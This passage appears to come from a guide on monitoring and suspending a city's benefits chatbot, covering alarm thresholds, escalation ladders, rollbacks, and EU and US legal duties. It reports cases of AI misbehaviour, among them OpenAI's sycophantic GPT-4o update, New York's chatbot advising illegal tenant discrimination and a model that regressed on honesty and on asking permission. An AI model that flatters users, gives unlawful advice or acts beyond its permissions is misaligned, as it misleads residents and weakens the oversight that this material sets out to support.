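Suppose Somali refusals rise to 6% every January because new benefit rules lead people to ask harder questions. The chart would raise an alarm after about 11 days, even though the assistant treats each kind of question as it did in December. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for AI agents that learn or face changing inputs.

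The city could compare each January with the previous one, but a single earlier January is weak evidence of what is normal. It could also give each kind of question its own baseline. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a similar chart for hospitals, in which each patient has their own expected risk. If the assistant normally refuses 10% of eviction questions and 2% of document questions, and the city wants to detect a doubling of either rate, a refusal of either kind of question adds 0.693 to the sum. Answering an eviction question subtracts 0.118, and answering a document question subtracts 0.021. An increase in eviction questions in January therefore doesn't raise the sum by itself.

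Comparing two groups also removes seasonal effects that they share. In a simulation by Chugg and colleagues, both groups' rates rose and fell in cycles, but one group's rate also drifted slowly upward. The bettor's money grew as the gap between the rates widened.

Any seasonal adjustment can hide a fault that returns every year. If the provider always loads the new income limits two weeks late, wrong answers in January will look normal. The specification test has no seasonal allowance, so it can still detect them.

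### When staff stop responding to alarms

Suppose the city runs 20 cumulative-sum charts, each with 2,000 requests a month and a limit of 5. It would get about 44 false alarms a year. If there are also three real faults, only about 6% of the alarms are real, and staff could reasonably assume the next one is false and ignore it.

Raising the limit from 5 to 8 cuts the false alarms to about two a year, so 60% of the alarms are real. A rise to 8% then takes an average of 6.4 days to detect instead of 3.7. A higher limit lengthens the delay roughly in proportion, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. For most groups, fewer false alarms are worth the longer delay. Where a few days' delay could lead to someone losing their home, the city can keep the limit at 5 and accept more false alarms.

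Staff should record whether each alarm turned out to be real. If most of the false alarms come from one chart, its baseline may be wrong. Correcting that baseline would reduce false alarms without making the other charts slower to detect changes.

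## From alarm to escalation, suspension or rollback

If the chart for Somali refusals raises an alarm late on a Friday, someone has to decide whether residents can keep using the assistant over the weekend, probably before anyone knows the cause. That decision is much easier if the city has already written down what staff may do, who may order it and how long it can last.

### A ladder of responses

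*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five ways to limit a model after release: blocking certain users, capping how much people can use it, removing features, prohibiting some uses, and shutting it down. The paper is meant for developers facing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen. A benefits office has smaller problems, but it also needs partial measures, because staff who can only leave a system on or turn it off will probably wait longer to act.

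The city's ladder might have six steps, with invented limits and sample sizes:

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any alarm, or several complaints with one likely cause | Monitoring officer on duty | Two working days, then close the case or move up | A written finding that nothing is wrong |
| Restrict a task | Signs of wrong answers on one topic that could cost someone money or a home | Benefits manager | 14 days | The repaired assistant passes that topic's test questions |
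| Send cases to people | One group's results fall below the minimum | Benefits manager and head of language services | 30 days, with a weekly check of the queue | 100 newly checked answers match the group's accepted level |
| Suspend entirely | One grave event, or a fault that staff can't confine to a topic or group | Officer on duty, then the director within 24 hours | 72 hours, then resume, roll back or withdraw | Staff know the cause and have removed it |
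| Roll back | The fault began with an update, and the old version does better on the same requests | The provider for the model, the city for its own instructions and documents | 48 hours to complete | The new version passes the old tests and the cases it failed |
| Withdraw | No version meets the minimum after 90 days, or the same fault keeps returning | City council | None | Full approval, as for a new system |

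Staff can skip steps, so a leak of personal data would lead straight to suspension. Acting alone, the officer on duty can stop the assistant but not restart it, since an unnecessary stop overnight usually does less harm than restarting it too soon. The time limits force someone to renew or end each measure, so that a temporary restriction doesn't become permanent because everyone has forgotten it.

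*Beyond Training* (2026) describes escalation at one provider, Anthropic, as limiting a customer's access, then suspending it and then terminating it. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes graded states for high-stakes systems, from "monitored" and "flagged" up to "critical", to support human decisions rather than replace them. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* recommends at least setting thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether a tool should stay in use. Some of the health organisations it describes make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. The city could similarly pair a benefits manager with an analyst and a digital services manager, so that someone who understands the figures and someone who understands the harm both see each alarm.

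### Rates and single events

Most alarms in a benefits office come from a rate, such as the share of Somali requests refused, but some events are serious enough to escalate after a single case. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even one case of smallpox. Their own framework for AI incidents has a similar list of events that trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, including a model helping with biological or chemical weapons and a developer losing control of a model.

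The city's list would be more modest and might include the assistant disclosing one resident's address to another, telling someone to ignore an eviction hearing, or changing bank details without permission. If any of these were reported, staff would suspend the assistant before checking whether the report was accurate.

The city should calculate rate triggers separately for each group, so that faults affecting small groups aren't missed. Gomez and colleagues praise the numerical thresholds in DORA, the EU's rules on technology failures in finance, which include an incident affecting more than 10% of users or lasting more than 24 hours. If the city applied the 10% threshold to all users together, a fault affecting every Somali speaker would probably never reach it, because Somali requests are only 2% of the total.

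Small incidents can also add up. People were using the Grok chatbot to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and a framework that assessed each image separately would have treated each as a limited harm. DORA requires firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. If the city's staff record a suspected cause with each complaint, five complaints from Somali speakers given the wrong appeal deadline count as one incident affecting five people.

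Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating persistent low-level harms when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. The city would still need its fixed minimum for faults present since launch. Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on only ten incidents, working through each on paper, so the test is better evidence of gaps in existing rules than of how well their framework works.

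### When stopping is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a fault is real, H the harm per day that stopping would avoid if it is, and C the daily cost of stopping. The city pays C whether or not the fault is real. Leaving the assistant running causes an average of pH in avoidable harm each day, so the city should suspend when

pH > C, or p > C / H

Suppose a fault produces about 13 extra wrong answers a day in Somali, and each costs a family about 750 in lost benefit, so H is roughly 10,000. Stopping the Somali service costs 2,000 a day in overtime and delays. The threshold is 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%. If the city suspended the service for a day on five occasions when the probability of a fault was exactly 20%, on average four of those suspensions would be unnecessary. The five suspensions would cost 10,000, and the one that was needed would avoid 10,000 of harm.

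A significance test takes no account of these costs, and its usual 5% level is the same for a spelling mistake as for an eviction. Suppose that one in ten earlier alarms of this kind was real, and that on Friday evening caseworkers check 10 Somali answers and find 3 wrong. At the baseline accuracy of 88%, three or more errors would occur 11% of the time, so the result isn't significant. But three errors in ten are about 3.1 times as likely if accuracy has fallen to 68%. The probability of a real fault therefore rises from 10% to

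0.1 × 3.1 / (0.1 × 3.1 + 0.9) = 26%

Leaving the service on would then cost an average of 2,600 a day, more than the 2,000 for stopping it. Staff can keep checking answers from the logs while the service is off. If the next 20 answers contain only two errors, the probability drops to about 2%, and staff can turn the service back on.

The calculation changes if the city can suspend the assistant for some topics only. Suppose it can stop the assistant from answering eligibility and eviction questions in Somali, at a cost of 500 a day, and avoid 8,000 of the harm. That is worthwhile at a probability above about 6%. Stopping the remaining Somali questions too would cost another 1,500 and avoid another 2,000, which is worthwhile only above 75%. At 26%, the city should restrict those two topics and leave the rest running.

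### Where the cost rule fails

H includes only the harms that someone thought to estimate, so it may be low simply because nobody has looked for others. Gomez and colleagues found that emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit existing severity scales, so two incidents that regulators had treated as severe did not reach the "severe" level in any category.

Adding up harm also hides who suffers it. A total of 10,000 a day could mean that 5,000 people lose 2 each, or that one family loses its home. After the update that damaged the Somali answers, a full rollback would give Somali speakers 400 more correct answers a month and English speakers 450 fewer, so there would be more correct answers overall if the update stayed. But the rollback would cut a Somali speaker's chance of a wrong answer from 32% to 12%, while raising an English speaker's from 7.5% to 8%. The city can guard against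 this by setting a limit on the harm to any one group that applies however much other groups gain.

The person applying the rule may not bear the costs. A manager whose budget pays the full 2,000 for stopping the assistant, but only 1,000 for handling appeals when it is wrong, would never suspend it, because the threshold would be an unreachable 200%. The calculation has to use residents' losses, including those of people who need the assistant at night when the office is closed.

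The probability can be a guess too, especially for a new kind of fault with no record of earlier alarms. If replacing the best estimate with 10% or 40% changes the decision, a partial restriction that causes little disruption is safer than relying on the formula.

### Whether human staff protect Somali speakers

If only the Somali answers are faulty, the city could send Somali speakers to caseworkers, but it may not have enough caseworkers who speak Somali. Suppose it has two, who each answer 25 requests a day. In a month of 21 working days, they can answer 1,050 of the 2,000 requests. The table assumes that the caseworkers answer 95% of their requests correctly, that half of the requests concern eligibility or eviction, and that the assistant is 68% accurate on every topic.

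| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers everything | 1,360 | 640 | 0 |
| Caseworkers answer everything they can | about 1,000 | about 50 | 950 |
| Caseworkers take eligibility and eviction, the assistant takes the rest | 1,630 | 370 | 0 |

Sending everyone to caseworkers nearly eliminates wrong answers, but almost half the requests go unanswered, and the queue grows every month. Someone with an eviction hearing on Thursday may be no better off in that queue than with a doubtful answer. Splitting the work by topic gives the most correct answers and assigns caseworkers to the topics where mistakes do the most damage. The city could reduce the remaining errors by replacing the assistant's answers about documents with a fixed page in Somali that a caseworker has checked.

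Access to a human can be very unequal across language groups. UnidosUS's *One Year Later* (2025) reports 348 test calls to Florida's call centre for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Spanish-speaking callers waited an average of 54 minutes for a person and English-speaking callers 13, and the line cut off 45% of Spanish calls but only 5% of English ones. UnidosUS campaigns for Hispanic Americans. Its callers hung up as soon as someone answered, so the figures measure access, not the quality of help. In *Bridging language barriers*, researchers posed as new Medicaid patients and tried to book a doctor in Los Angeles and Houston. Spanish speakers in Houston waited about seven days longer than English speakers, and Mandarin speakers in Los Angeles waited 14 days longer.

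The city therefore has to monitor the human queue as it monitored the assistant. It needs a maximum wait for Somali speakers and a plan for when waits exceed it, such as bringing in telephone interpreters to work with English-speaking caseworkers. It could also let residents choose between waiting and using the assistant with a clear warning. Suspending the assistant for everyone would treat the languages equally, but it would send another 98,000 requests a month to the same office.

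### What a rollback needs

To roll back, the city needs a copy of everything that shaped the old version's behaviour: the model, its instructions, its filters and the documents it consulted. Saving only the model's version number isn't enough. According to Anthropic, an instruction to write less that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 affected Opus 4.6 as well as the newer Opus 4.7, so a user who switched back to the older model would still have had the problem. But restoring an exact copy may bring back last year's income limit along with last month's better behaviour. Staff can avoid this by keeping the benefit rules in a separate file.

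The old version also needs servers to run on. Providers eventually retire old models, and *Beyond Training* says they should have procedures for this, including a published timetable and notice to customers. The city could ask in its contract for the previous version to remain available for, say, 90 days after each update. With enough capacity to run both versions, it could send only Somali requests to the old one, which would recover the 400 correct answers without losing the 450 in English.

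Finally, someone has to show that the old version is safer. Old software contributed to a failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, in August 2012. The SEC, the US financial regulator, found that the firm had left in its system an unused function that a change in 2005 had made defective. In 2012 the firm installed new code on seven of its eight servers. According to *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, those seven processed customers' orders correctly, but the eighth activated the old function and sent out a continuous stream of unintended orders. Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to check the installation.

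An earlier version of an AI model may contain a fault that the update repaired, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw several versions when it isn't clear that an older one would solve the problem. To check whether it would, staff can run the failed requests and a random sample of recent ones through both versions. They need the random sample because the failed requests alone would favour the old version, which might do worse on questions the new one answers correctly. *Beyond Training* describes an update cycle with a "shadow" stage, in which a version typically processes real requests without users seeing its answers. Running the old version this way for a few weeks after each update would give the city a current comparison and a working replacement.

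### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

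OpenAI's tests and user trial had favoured the update. Some expert testers had doubts, but they did not flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related behaviour, but its release process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers therefore had to choose between favourable results and a few people's impressions, and they relied on the results.

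OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and watched user feedback and internal signals for the next two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's instructions, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

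Changing the instructions first let OpenAI reduce the harm before it finished the slower repair. It also acted without a full explanation. Several days later, it still described its view of the causes as an early assessment. This account comes from OpenAI and includes no estimate of how many people the flattery harmed.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect measures or testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the company has since cancelled that model's release because it had become worse at honesty and at asking permission. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to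 be subtle. Without an announcement, a deployer has less information to explain a sudden change in its figures.

### Reversals and suspensions in 2026

Anthropic took much longer to undo two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
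| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the faults. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, which took more than a week to find. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning setting, because tests had shown much shorter waits and only slightly worse results. When users complained, it first made the setting easier to change, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic eventually restored the old default. Some users had cancelled their subscriptions by then, and Fortune (2026) reports that several felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

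The cost rule suggests that Anthropic could have restored the old reasoning setting sooner, without first knowing the cause of every complaint. Doing so would have made responses somewhat slower for users, and the company could have reversed the change the next day if the complaints continued. The bug, however, had to be found before anyone could remove it.

Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes how a police force in England suspended a system because of a possible difference between groups. The system uses cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and the force had last used it in August 2025. One study the force commissioned, from Cambridge University, found the system significantly more likely to identify Black people on the list than people on it from other ethnic groups. A second, from the National Physical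 Laboratory, found a difference in the same direction between Black and white men, but it was not statistically significant.

The force says it paused because of potential bias that the second study hadn't confirmed. That is consistent with acting before proof, but Computer Weekly could not establish what specifically prompted the decision. The force then worked with the supplier to review the results and update the software, obtained another academic assessment and revised its procedures. It now says it is confident enough to resume. Its statement gave no figure that the system had to reach before use resumed, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference shrank or the force became more willing to accept it. The public learned of the pause from a regulator's audit.

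### Fixed triggers against judgement

The main argument for fixed triggers is that organisations find reasons not to suspend a system. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 journalists showed that it gave illegal advice, such as telling landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that the mayor acknowledged some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. In a recording quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), a speaker recalls a city commissioner's team asking "How do we get to yes?" in response to concerns.

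The city added warnings, improved some answers and appeared to narrow what the chatbot would discuss. In December 2025 an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025) found that the chatbot's answers were still not consistently accurate, and the agency responsible for the wider programme rejected every recommendation. A new mayor's administration took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first reports. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the mayor called it "functionally unusable" and presented removing it as a way to save money. It would have been much harder for officials to delay if a written rule had required them to remove the housing topic after one illegal answer and keep it offline until someone fixed the problem.

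Private companies face similar pressure. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer that withdraws a model may lose money, damage its reputation and fall behind less careful rivals. They also worry that companies will become less willing to act once customers have built products on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few businesses depended on either.

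But a trigger works only if someone measures the relevant behaviour. No threshold on OpenAI's existing tests would have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the results looked good. The testers' unease was better evidence. At Anthropic, users noticed the decline in Claude Code before the company's tests detected it. Fixed triggers can also cause false alarms, and a badly chosen one may shut down a useful service every January when residents start asking harder questions.

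Medical trials combine the two approaches. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several companies paused trials of vaccines or treatments when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product was responsible. Independent experts then investigated and advised on whether to restart. O'Brien and colleagues, who describe these cases, acknowledge that one was controversial. The process can also be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

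For AI systems, they suggest acting automatically when harm would happen too fast for a person to intervene, and having people decide when a case needs careful thought or falls outside the thresholds. They also mention the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. The city could give its Somali-speaking caseworkers the same power over one topic in Somali. If a caseworker read three answers that seemed wrong in a way no chart tracks, the assistant would stop answering questions on that topic in Somali until the benefits manager had reviewed the three answers.

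Either a fixed trigger or staff judgement can stop the assistant, but judgement alone shouldn't keep it running after a trigger. A manager who wants to keep it running would need to write down the reason and get a signature from someone whose budget isn't affected by the stoppage. The exception would expire after 48 hours unless both people renewed it.

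## Legal duties to monitor, report and suspend

So far the city has written its own rules for when to stop the assistant. If the city is in the EU and the assistant counts as high-risk, the AI Act will add others. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services".

The assistant may not belong on this list, because it tells residents whether they seem to qualify and leaves the decision to caseworkers. Under the amended Act, as printed by Osborne Clarke, its classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system advertised as an eligibility checker is probably high-risk, while one advertised as a guide to the benefit rules may not be, even if residents use both in the same way.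 What follows assumes that the assistant is high-risk.

### The EU duties in order

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, the provider has to run a monitoring system even before anything goes wrong. The monitoring system must be proportionate to the risks and based on a written plan. The provider has to collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers can supply some of the data, although police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data. The article doesn't list any measures that the plan must include, and it doesn't require separate figures for different groups.

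The European Commission's text of *Article 26* also requires the city to monitor the assistant "on the basis of the instructions for use". Article 15 requires providers to state accuracy levels in those instructions. If the instructions give a figure for each language, the city can compare its Somali results with the Somali figure. If they give only an overall figure, the city could follow them and still miss the Somali failure, because overall accuracy rose slightly after that update. The city must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

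Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend a system when it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 79* limits "risk" to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and otherwise uses the definition in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, a law on product checks. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The city doesn't need proof of harm to suspend a system, but neither law gives an error rate at which harm stops being acceptable.

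A provider that becomes aware of such a risk must immediately investigate the cause, together with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authority. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers, even if no one is at risk. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system out of use where deployers already have it.

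Some events also require a formal report from the provider. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that the system caused it or probably did. The latest date depends on the kind of incident:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement", roughly one that affects people in several EU countries | 2 days |
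| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The first formal report can be incomplete. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The provider should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version before trying any repair.

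The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But the time limits run from the day someone becomes aware of the incident, so an organisation that never checks its system's answers may never learn of an incident it should report.

The authority has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures. Even without a report, if it has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company's response is inadequate, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country.

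The only numerical limits in these five articles are time limits. None of the articles sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum refusal rate or a maximum gap between groups.

### Which EU duties apply now

The amendments of July 2026, which also widened the permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. This is the position in December 2026:

| Articles | Start date | Effect now |
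|---|---|---|
| 20 and 26 (correct, monitor, suspend) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Not in force |
| 72 and 73 (monitoring plan, incident reports) | 2 August 2026 | Little or none, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that define those start later |
| 79 (authorities' powers) | 2 August 2026 | In force, but authorities can enforce only requirements that already apply |

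The Commission must also publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of listed systems three months to use it before their duties begin.

Some systems already on the market will have more time to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments clarified which systems qualify for this grace period. A city already using an assistant may therefore wait well beyond 2027 for legal protection, but it can write the same duties into its contract with the provider now.

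### Applying the duty to suspend to the Somali answers

Suppose the duties are in force, the city's baseline accuracy for Somali is 88%, and caseworkers find only 68 of 100 new answers correct. The Wilson interval runs from 58% to 76%, so accuracy has clearly fallen. The city still has to decide whether the assistant presents a risk in the legal sense.

It probably does. A wrong answer can cost a family money or a home, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language. The provider could reply that residents remain free to apply and that caseworkers make the decisions, but that argument is weak if people who are told they don't qualify never apply. With nearly a third of answers wrong, the city would struggle to call the harm acceptable. If accuracy had fallen only to 83%, two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same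 wording.

It is also unclear when a city must suspend the service. On the Friday evening when caseworkers had found three errors in ten answers, the probability of a real fault was 26%. Article 26(5) doesn't specify how probable a risk must be before there is "reason to consider" that a system "may" present one, although the wording sounds like a low threshold. It also doesn't mention the disadvantages of stopping, which the city's own rule weighs against the harm. One city could suspend the service that evening, while another could check 20 more answers first and argue that it had not yet had reason to act.

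Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system" and doesn't mention partial suspension. Read literally, this would stop the English and Spanish services too. A more sensible reading is that the city must suspend only the use that presents the risk, which here is the Somali service. Splitting Somali requests by topic produced the most correct answers in the earlier comparison, but it would be harder to defend because the assistant would still answer some Somali questions with 68% accuracy. Since the city has to notify the authority anyway, it could propose a partial suspension and ask whether the authority objects.

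If the provider's instructions list only English and Spanish as supported languages, the city already breaches its separate duty to follow them by offering the assistant in Somali, and it should stop doing so whether or not accuracy has fallen. Article 26(5) gives no condition for restarting, so the city would have to rely on its own.

If a family loses its home after a wrong answer, the city may also have a serious incident to report. The Act's definition covers indirect harm, but it isn't clear whether an eviction counts as serious harm to health or property, or whether the wrong answer breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. Telling the provider straight away takes the city little effort, and the provider may know of similar cases elsewhere.

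### The US memorandum on federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This memorandum, known as M-25-21, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. It governs only agencies' own use of AI and gives the public no rights. It wouldn't cover a city, but it would cover a federal housing agency with a similar assistant.

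AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This can be true even if a person oversees the decision. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including handling public housing applications and providing translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing.

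For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before launch and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must keep testing the system and have people review it periodically, where feasible. This monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in how people use it. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

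An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these minimum practices. If a system performs below an "appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the problem is fixed. If the agency can't properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the system altogether. As in the EU, the text gives no figure for an appropriate level.

The practices have two main exceptions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

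### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses of AI into compliance or stop them. The government technology news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had applied every practice and paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring procedures were still in progress and nobody had completed the independent review.

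Other agencies reclassified uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, one of them Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop. Waivers were rare, but Energy used one to skip the independent review of a document-search tool, even though it didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

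Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department downgraded a border identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. It also moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operating since September 2025. But it raised one airport-screening tool to high-impact and retired a system that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond.

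These reports are better evidence that agencies completed the paperwork than of how well the systems work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies write the inventories themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. Even a fully completed inventory doesn't show that anyone found and fixed a fault.

### Open standards against numerical limits

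An open standard can cover very different systems. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, argue that government-wide rules must be specific enough to follow but general enough for uses as varied as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. No single accuracy figure would suit both uses. An open standard can also cover a single grave event or a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure.

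A numerical limit also needs a measurement rule. Suppose the law required at least 80% accuracy in every language, tested on 30 answers a month. A service that was 88% accurate would fail in about 6% of months and have a 53% chance of failing at least once a year, while one that was only 68% accurate would pass in about 11% of months. Applying the limit to all users together would remove most of this noise but hide the Somali failure.

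The argument for numeric thresholds is that organisations tend to interpret an open standard in their own favour. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, often because the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Friedler, who worked on the earlier version of the memorandum under President Biden, told FedScoop that this phrase may confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

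In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the agency reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic supplies the real basis for the decision. That is plausible if officials have time for this review. Two months later, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. An official with too little time to check the AI's recommendations may simply accept them, whatever role the inventory lists for that official.

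The American evidence is only indirect, because "principal basis" determines which systems the rules cover, not when an agency must suspend one. Some of the new labels may also be right, since an office assistant that drafts emails probably isn't high-impact. But a city that would have to close a popular service has a similar incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. Clearer wording would help even without a number. Friedler suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine.

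A reasonable compromise would keep the open standard and require each organisation to set its own numbers in advance. For each group, a monitoring plan could state the lowest acceptable accuracy, the highest acceptable refusal rate, how many cases staff will check, and who decides when a result falls short. Organisations might choose lenient figures, but an authority can challenge a written figure more easily than an unrecorded judgement. The Commission could include these fields in its 2027 template, although guidance alone may not make them compulsory.

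## When testing must be repeated after an update

An update can make the accuracy and refusal figures in a monitoring plan wrong, because staff measured them before the system changed. The city can't repeat every test after every small change, so it has to work out which behaviour each change could have affected.

### Which changes call for which tests

| What changes | Example | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|
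| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The provider replaces the model or trains it further | Every test in every language, on both versions |
| System prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request | The city tells the assistant to keep answers short | Accuracy and refusals in every language |
| Filter | The provider blocks a new topic | Allowed and prohibited requests in every language |
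| Reference data | The council raises the income limit | Questions on the new rule, and a sample on rules that stayed the same |
| Tools | The assistant can now submit forms | Whether it stays within its permission and reports accurately, including when a tool fails |
| Serving hardware or software | The provider moves the model to different chips | A fixed set of questions, each run several times, including some long ones |
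| Something the supplier didn't announce | Unknown | The same fixed set, then every test if the answers have changed |
| Users | A charity starts sending refugees to the assistant | New questions based on what these users ask, and a baseline for them |

A change to the system prompt needs almost as much testing as new weights, because one added sentence can affect every answer. An instruction to write less made Claude Code worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

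When new users arrive, the software stays the same, so running the old questions again would show no change. The city needs new questions, because the old ones may not cover what refugees ask.

An assistant that can use tools also needs tests of its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two models, lists separate tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. Another test covers cases that users had flagged. The city could likewise turn every confirmed complaint into a test question. OpenAI also retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that it had found in earlier rounds of testing.

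### Testing both versions on the same questions

In a paired test, staff put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the old version answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 930:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 30 |

The update has fixed 50 answers and broken 40, so the number of correct answers rises by only 10. Staff should read the 40 broken answers to see whether they have anything in common. Of the 1,000 questions, 200 are in Somali, and these account for 15 of the broken answers but only 3 of the fixed ones. Accuracy in Somali has fallen from 176 out of 200 (88%) to 164 (82%).

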